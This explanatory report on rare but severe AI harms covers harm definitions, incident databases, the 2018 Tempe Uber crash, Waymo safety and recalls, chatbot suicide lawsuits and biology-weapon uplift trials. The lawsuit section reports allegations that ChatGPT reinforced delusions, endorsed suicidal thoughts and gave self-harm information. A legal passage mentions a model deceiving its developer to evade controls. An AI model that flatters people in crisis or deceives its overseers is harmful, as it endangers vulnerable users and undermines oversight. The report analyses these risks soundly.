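# Rare but severe harms from AI: physical harm, large-scale misuse and irreversible damage

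## Harm, hazard, severity and frequency

Most publicly recorded harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are limited, such as when a lawyer files a brief with invented citations or a family loses a few thousand dollars to a voice-cloning scam. A much smaller number involve deaths, serious injuries or irreparable losses. Governments also prepare for events larger than any on record, such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

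Severe harm can occur because an AI system fails, as when driving software does not recognise a pedestrian in time, or because a person uses a system to hurt others. The worst events of both kinds are far rarer than wrong answers or petty fraud, but one of them could do more harm than a great many of those. People disagree about whether rare, severe events need different safeguards, and the disagreement is hard to follow until words like "harm", "risk" and "rare" are defined.

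### Harm and hazard

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out a framework written after CSET had annotated about 100 AI incidents. In this framework, an AI harm has four parts: an AI system, an entity that suffers (a person, a company, a building, the natural environment), the damage itself, and a direct link between the damage and the system's behaviour. The link is the strictest requirement, because the harm must be one that would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. CSET gives the example of a child who dials a random number on a phone with a built-in AI assistant and runs up an expensive call. Although the phone contains AI, this is not an AI harm because the assistant played no part in the call.

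Hoffmann and Frase separate "harm events", in which damage definitely occurred, from "harm issues", in which it did not occur but reasonably could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which the damage was imminent. Their term "AI harm" covers all of these, which makes it awkward for measuring how much damage AI has done. This report therefore uses "harm" only for damage that has actually happened to people, property or institutions. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. Driving software that fails to recognise some pedestrians is a hazard on every trip, and a car that brakes just short of someone has had a near miss. A hazard of this kind became a harm in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber hit and killed a pedestrian. CSET attributes the collision to a model that struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians.

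The evidence for some hazards is stronger than for others. CSET calls a harm "probable" when a system is already in use and identifiable people are exposed to it. A harm is "implied" when there is only indirect evidence. For example, one research team built X-ray software from commonly used training data and found that it under-diagnosed some groups of patients, but did not examine the products that hospitals use. A "speculative" harm requires a system or capability that does not exist. CSET's example is a US AI system that accidentally launches nuclear weapons and kills millions, which is speculative because no AI system controls US nuclear weapons. The largest imagined losses tend to be speculative, with no exposed population to observe.

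Physical injury is a tangible harm in the CSET framework, meaning that a third party can observe and verify it. Psychological harm and loss of trust are intangible, and reasonable people often disagree about whether they occurred. Deaths are therefore among the easier harms to count, but people can still dispute whether an AI system caused a given death, as they do in the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

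Laws and databases distinguish harm from hazard differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the European Union's AI Act ties a "serious incident" mainly to harm that has happened. California's law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) also covers one kind of event before any harm occurs, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

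### Safety, security and the three kinds of risk

Safety is protection against unintended harm, which usually arises when data, users or conditions differ from those a system was built for. Security is protection against deliberate harm, whether the attacker uses the AI system as a tool or tampers with it. CSET describes a hypothetical attacker who does both by breaking into the AI of a self-driving car and steering it into a building.

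A long period without accidents is better evidence about future accidents than a long period without attacks is about future attacks, because attackers, unlike hazards such as icy roads, search for weaknesses.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a related division. Written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, it sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use, or misuse, covers scams and other crime, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliability and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy, come from the wide use of AI and can arise without a fault or an attacker.

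This report covers severe harms from misuse and malfunctions. It leaves out systemic risks, which may turn out to matter as much, because they build up gradually and involve no single event whose size and frequency one could estimate. It uses "malfunction" slightly more broadly than Bengio and colleagues, who consider only general-purpose systems, so that the term includes robotaxis, which are not general-purpose but can kill people.

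### Severity, frequency and expected loss

Severity is how much damage one event does: a number of deaths, a sum of money, or only a rank on a scale. Frequency is how often an event happens, always per something, such as per use, per mile or per year. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in defining risk as "the magnitude and likelihood of harm", which puts the two together. Expected loss combines them by arithmetic. Multiply the probability of each possible event by the loss if it happens, and add up the results:

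expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + p₃ × L₃ + …

Suppose, for illustration, that AI-assisted fraud occurs a million times a year and costs $1,000 each time, for a total loss of $1 billion a year. Suppose each year also brings a 1% chance of a disaster costing $200 billion. The disaster's expected loss is $2 billion a year, twice that of the fraud. Yet the chance of ten years passing without the disaster is about 90%, so a record of those years would most likely contain ten million frauds and no disaster. The expected loss is also only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it, which are the hardest figures to obtain for events without precedent.

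### Why "rare" needs a denominator

If people hold a billion chatbot conversations a day, an event that happens once in ten million conversations happens 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot needs the frequency per conversation, while a health ministry needs the number per year.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025, and 0.15% of that is nearly 1.3 million people a week.

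Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use the systems, and how much harm each use does. They tried to separate use from harm per use for US conversations in which people seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds because use tripled, even though their share of all such conversations fell from about 60% to about 33%.

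The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's figures for its own models to all chatbots. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the calculation with assumed margins of error, 58.6% of the simulations showed rising use with falling harm per use, 31.6% were inconclusive, and 9.8% showed rising harm per use.

There may be no usable denominator for misuse, because attackers do not declare themselves and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues therefore had to leave cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassified.

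### What the incident records contain

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI harm. The best-known public list is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that indexes "harms or near harms" from AI in use. Its incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run the AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify the database's entries. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor, which collects news reports automatically and lists about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

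The OECD's total includes hazards, and its automatic collection lets in duplicates, so it does not show ten times as much damage. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general commentary. By contrast, the AI Incident Database had only 12 matching entries for 2025, but two of them described behaviour across whole platforms, and the 12 together covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations. One "incident" can therefore be a single death or thousands of conversations. Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems how to decide when a recurring failure counts as one incident and when it counts as many.

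Deliberate misuse makes up a growing part of the AI Incident Database. In an early machine classification of 988 entries, which the database still displays, 283 were attributed to malicious actors and 261 to system failures. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that by 10 June 2026 the database had 1,498 entries, with 567 attributed to malicious actors and 314 to system failures. Fraud and disinformation account for much of the growth. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 27 of the 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026 under scams and impersonation, and 18 under physical-world systems. Those 18 include a delivery robot that crashed into a bus shelter and a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke.

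The tracker rates each incident separately for 13 kinds of harm, on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind under Negligible, so a voice-cloning scam is rated Negligible for physical harm. Most incidents are therefore rated Negligible in any one category. For direct financial harm, Giudici and colleagues found 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents at level 1 and ten (0.7%) at level 5.

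Physical harm is reported as an index of severity rather than as counts, but an upper limit on the number of severe incidents can be calculated from it. The index would be 0.25 if every incident were at level 1, and it rises with the average rating. Direct physical harm scores 0.2730, which corresponds to an average rating of about 1.14. If hardly any incidents are rated 0, at most about 70 of the 1,498, fewer than one in twenty, can be at level 4 or 5. The true number is lower, because injuries at level 2 or 3 also raise the average.

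Older ratings by human annotators show a similar pattern. CSET's ratings of about 100 early incidents, available in the AI Incident Database, list 46 as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. "Severe" includes cases in which a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or nearly so. It also includes some non-physical damage, so six is again an upper figure for serious physical harm.

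These ratings are imprecise. In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models did at least as well against the experts' joint verdict, which is reassuring about the models, but the scale itself seems hard to apply consistently. Earlier spot-checks in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) suggested that about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. Only ten incidents are at the top level for financial harm, so a handful of such errors would change the count by half. The levels are also only ranks. Level 5 is not necessarily five times as bad as level 1, so nobody can calculate an expected loss from them.

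A deeper limit is that the database depends on the press. Atherton, one of its editors, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI harms. Editors' choices also affect what the database contains. The summer 2026 batch includes a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton decided to work back through the local coverage there. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based lists favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Because a death is more likely to make the news than a bad answer, severe physical harms probably take up a larger share of the database than of AI harm in the world. Their absolute number is still too low, since the database omits every case in which nobody suspected that an AI system was involved. For example, if a patient follows a chatbot's bad advice at home and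 dies, the death may not appear in any list.

Near misses are the largest gap in the records for anyone studying disasters. They usually far outnumber disasters, so other high-risk industries collect reports of them systematically. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted system for doing this. Newspapers seldom have a reason to cover a near miss that harmed nobody.

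## Physical harm from AI failures

An AI system's output, such as an object label, a steering command or a paragraph of text, injures someone only when a machine or a person acts on it. Sometimes a machine does, as when driving software controls the brakes or a factory controller moves a robot arm. Sometimes a person does, as when a patient stops taking a drug because of what a chatbot wrote. Some cases fall in between, such as the surgical navigation system in Atherton's summer 2026 batch that allegedly contributed to a stroke. Systems of this type show surgeons where their instruments are, but the surgeons do the cutting.

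The evidence is usually better when a machine acts directly than when a person acts on an AI system's output. The machine's logs often record what its sensors registered and which command followed, so investigators can reconstruct the failure and test what another design would have done. When a person acts on an output, the logs don't record what the person did with it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's data, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the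 software registered.

| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane | Continued |
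| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. The car was still 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and a simple calculation suggests that braking within the software's limits would have stopped it in about 40 metres.

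The software failed to predict where Herzberg was going. It normally combined an object's recent movement with a typical goal for that kind of object, so it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. Whenever it changed an object's label, it discarded the record of that object's movement. Herzberg's label kept changing, so the software repeatedly lost her movement history and treated her as either stationary or travelling along the neighbouring lane, when she was walking across the road towards the car's lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

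The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, but did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second pause before any emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. During that second the car travelled about 19 metres and gave the operator no warning. The software then determined that braking at up to 7 metres per second squared could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation, Uber had designed it only to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to make the impact less severe.

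The Volvo also had factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the simulations may overstate the system's performance, though the margin is large.

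The operator was the last safeguard. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg and braked only afterwards.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The board called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Streetsblog USA, citing Bloomberg, reports that Uber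 had cut the number of operators per car from two to one five months earlier.

CSET's short description of the crash covers only one of several failures, the model's difficulty classifying jaywalkers. Herzberg would have had a better chance if the software had kept its record of her movement, if the factory brakes had been active or if the operator had been watching the road. Uber changed the software after the crash and, according to Fortune (2019), told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

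### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have now driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers, at least on injuries. The newest large set of figures comes from Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, which means Waymo's cars had about three such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

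Waymo has an interest in this result, but outsiders can check much of it. The crash counts come from mandatory reports to the US road-safety regulator, Waymo publishes its data for download, and its method has appeared in peer-reviewed papers, although its own researchers wrote most of them. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, because police never hear of many minor crashes. This adjustment favors Waymo by raising the human rate, but without it that rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, still nearly four times Waymo's. The comparison for serious injuries doesn't include this adjustment.

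The average human driver is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis make existing traffic safer, but that average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. An attentive, sober driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions. The figures leave out freeways, where the company had driven too few miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because even 271 million miles are too few to show a statistically reliable difference.

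Investigators can learn little about a self-driving car's software from a single death unless they know how the crash unfolded. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes an August 2026 crash in Dallas in which, according to police, a car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's statistics count crashes regardless of fault, so they would include a death like this if it happened in the area they cover. In October, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a freeway in Vallejo, California. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) says the car was reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode, but that alone does not show whether the software failed. After the Tempe crash, investigators took 20 months to publish their account of what the car had detected and what its operator was doing.

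### Chatbots, suicide and violence

Most of the prominent court cases over chatbots and physical harm are against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that San Francisco judge Stephen M. Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 of these cases and pause them until a trial judge was assigned. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves.

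One of the best-known suits concerns Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT caused his death. MLex's *Matthew and Maria Raine* lists their claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits over these deaths. In one, the executor of Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg that he was a "warrior with divine purpose". In the other, Soelberg's own estate and a relative allege that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI has failed to get the family's suit stopped, but that does not establish that the allegations are true.

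Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits on 16 October and expected them to join the coordinated cases. One is over the death of Mathias Habib, 15. According to the complaint, he came to see death as freedom through conversations with ChatGPT. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of conversations with ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

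Other plaintiffs blame medical advice from ChatGPT. The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, allege that before her death ChatGPT helped her stop taking the medication that controlled her seizures. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested whether stopping the drug contributed to her death. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that wrong advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

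In a few suits, the victim was someone other than the user. A woman who says ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her won a temporary order that kept his account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

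These rulings concern procedure and temporary protection. They establish that the claims are serious enough to litigate, but not that a chatbot caused a death.

### Why causation is hard to prove

Under CSET's test, deciding whether a suicide is an AI harm means working out what the person would have done if the chatbot had replied differently or had not existed. Nobody can simulate the last months of a person's life to find out, whereas Volvo could simulate the crash in Tempe 20 times.

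ChatGPT has so many users that some suicides will follow conversations with it by coincidence. At an illustrative rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, which is close to the worldwide rate, 85,000 of its roughly 850 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have written to it about their despair. A distressing transcript from the weeks before a death is therefore weak evidence of causation unless it shows more than that the person was suicidal and used a chatbot.

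By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, another 850 people would die each year, but the increase would be hard to see in national statistics and nobody could tell which deaths ChatGPT had caused. If it lowered the rate by 1%, 850 people would survive each year, and none of them would have a reason to sue. Lawsuits can reveal only the harm, so counting them does little to establish whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates of harmful conversations also don't show how many of those conversations led to an injury.

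Mental illness makes it even harder to tell whether a chatbot caused the harm in an individual case. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, the plaintiff had bipolar disorder and shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He says the chatbot drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness could have caused the delusions, the long conversations and the attempt on its own, or it could have made him unusually susceptible to a chatbot that agreed with him. The Habib family's lawyers stress that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If true, this removes one rival explanation, though some suicides have no identifiable cause.

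Causation is easier to establish when the advice was specific and its physical effect is well understood. Stopping an anti-seizure drug can cause seizures, so the Wan case may depend mainly on whether she would have stopped without the chatbot's help and whether a seizure killed her. The effect of encouraging someone to die is less predictable, but a transcript of a chatbot repeatedly discouraging someone from seeking help is much stronger evidence than one where it only fails to suggest a hotline.

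Courts need only find that causation is more likely than not, a lower standard than most researchers would accept. But they also consider whether the company owed the victim a duty and could have foreseen the harm, so OpenAI could win a case in which its chatbot did contribute to a death. Comparing similar users who happened to talk to different versions of a model would give better evidence of the overall effect, and OpenAI holds most of the data needed to do this.

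### One fault in a whole fleet

About 36,560 people died in crashes on US roads in 2018, according to NTSB testimony to the Senate. These deaths came from many separate crashes, and if the crashes were fully independent, chance alone would move the annual total by only about 200. Failures in driverless cars are less independent because thousands of the cars run the same software. The other Volvos in Uber's test fleet had the same system as the car that killed Herzberg, so they presumably had the same inability to deal with jaywalkers.

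Suppose a company runs 4,000 cars, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance of a serious crash on any given day. The fleet will average one crash a day. If the cars fail independently, a day with ten or more crashes will come about once in nine million days. If they always fail together, all 4,000 will crash on one day in 4,000, on average, and none will crash on the other days. The average is still one crash a day, so it doesn't reveal the danger. A clean record wouldn't rule it out either, because there is a 40% chance that ten years will pass without a single crash.

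Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 fall between these extremes. In June the company recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that every recalled car had the fault. It was Waymo's fourth recall in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026).

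Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November, after three had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. The department said such incursions had recurred despite corrective measures. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries.

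Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that the cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives the number of cars as 3,871 rather than 4,488, but also reports that Waymo was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem.

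Thousands of cars had the same fault, but only a handful drove into closed lanes, because a car had to come across a closure first and closures occur at different times and places. A whole fleet would fail at once only if the cars shared a trigger as well as a fault. The trigger could be a bad software update that reached every car overnight, or a power cut that put out a city's traffic lights. Such an event could injure far more people than any single crash, though only a limited number of cars would be on the road at the time and many would probably stop safely.

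Shared software also lets a company stop or repair every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. California's order covered one state, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market. Such control limits the damage only if someone notices the fault early and the repair works, and the June recall had not solved the problem.

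Chatbots have the same structure, with far more users. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the coordinated suits against OpenAI all arise from one model, GPT-4o. If GPT-4o did have a dangerous tendency to agree with people in crisis, that tendency was present in every conversation, but people encountered it in different homes and different months. Their deaths would look unrelated, and the records would show a severe event only if someone counted those deaths together.

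## Misuse for biological and chemical weapons

Someone who wants to kill many people could use an AI model to learn how to do it with biological or chemical weapons. No attack on record was made possible by AI, so researchers measure the hazard by comparing what people can do with and without it. Nearly all the published trials concern biology, and much less is publicly known about chemical weapons.

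### What uplift measures

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they have. A model that correctly repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. To measure uplift, researchers usually give one group AI and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how many people in each group succeed. The comparison is often a risk ratio:

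risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate. Chance can change the ratio a lot in a small trial, so researchers also report a 95% interval. This is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes 1, the trial does not show whether AI helped or hindered.

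The ratio of success rates with and without AI doesn't show how many more people succeed. Going from 1 success in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 gives the same ratio as going from 20% to 60%, but the second change adds 400 successes per 1,000 people instead of 2. The ratio also depends on what the comparison group can use. If that group has only the internet, the trial measures everything AI contributes, which may be much more than a new model adds to the models people can already download.

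### Knowledge: tests at a computer

Language models score very well on biology questions. METR, which evaluates AI models, notes that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Anthropic reports that its Claude models went from below expert level on the same test to comfortably above it within a year.

Those scores come from models working alone, and an untrained person may not get the same answers from the models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems, the longest of which took up to 13 hours. With AI, participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Without it, they had only the internet and had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

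AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer in each group. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, which is still a large effect. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it, while experts without AI scored 0.222. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had at most 30 minutes for each question.

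Even with AI, the novices' adjusted accuracy was below 20%. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' abilities. AI gave no measurable help on one of the eight problem sets, a long design exercise, where participants scored 0.534 with it and 0.582 without it. Everyone doing that exercise had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the part of the work where AI would have been useful.

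The models' safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with them. However, people may not mention every refusal, and many of the questions had legitimate uses that a safeguard might rightly allow.

### Skill: eight weeks in a laboratory

Someone who can answer a question about an experiment may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of how much AI helps people with hands-on laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that modelled the work of building a virus,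 using low-risk materials.

Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory but had to choose their own instructions and supplies. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals by those filters cannot explain the outcome.

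The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). AI seems to have helped most with the first core task, which people with AI completed about six days sooner. The difference in success rates on that task fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions.

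Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

A smaller, earlier trial had instead suggested that AI helps. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work to carry out a routine three-day procedure. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the ChatGPT group would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

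After a second attempt, four volunteers in the AI group had finished. The paper reports three for the other group, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the pilot is better evidence that such trials are possible than that AI helps. While the team was designing the study, volunteers used an earlier version of ChatGPT, whose instructions kept referring to a red button on equipment that had none.

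### What nine finishers can show

In Hong and colleagues' trial, the risk ratio for finishing the core tasks was 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the result would have been reported as a small benefit.

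Hong and colleagues had planned for many more participants to finish. They calculate that, with so few finishers, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't rule out a real one.

The trial is much better at ruling out a very large effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish, or about 21 people, but only four did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. A simple calculation from four finishers among the 77 people in the AI group suggests that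 the true rate for similar novices, with the same models and the same amount of time, was probably below about 13%.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helped at all. For the full core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

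They also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be, because getting through an early step puts a person in a position to reach the later ones. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices a modest benefit, too small or too early in the work to change how many finished in eight weeks.

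Five people in the comparison group, who had no AI and almost no experience, completed the core tasks, so such work is not wholly beyond novices. But they had a laboratory, supplies and a stand-in that is easier to make than some dangerous viruses, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. Someone planning an attack would have to get the laboratory and supplies and combine the tasks without attracting attention.

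### Unskilled hands or bad advice

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study used much the same generation of models as those in Hong and colleagues' study, so better models cannot explain why AI helped so much more in one than in the other. Part of the difference comes from how each study measured success. In the computer-based study, every extra correct answer raised the average score. In the laboratory study, participants counted as successful only if they completed all three tasks, so help with the first did not change the result for someone who failed the second.

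Many people regard a lack of tacit knowledge, meaning hands-on know-how that is hard to write down, as the main barrier between a malicious novice and a weapon. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term groups together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but may need years to learn how to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. Jia and colleagues think biosecurity professionals rely too much on basic techniques as a barrier, since many people have biological training, and US universities alone awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

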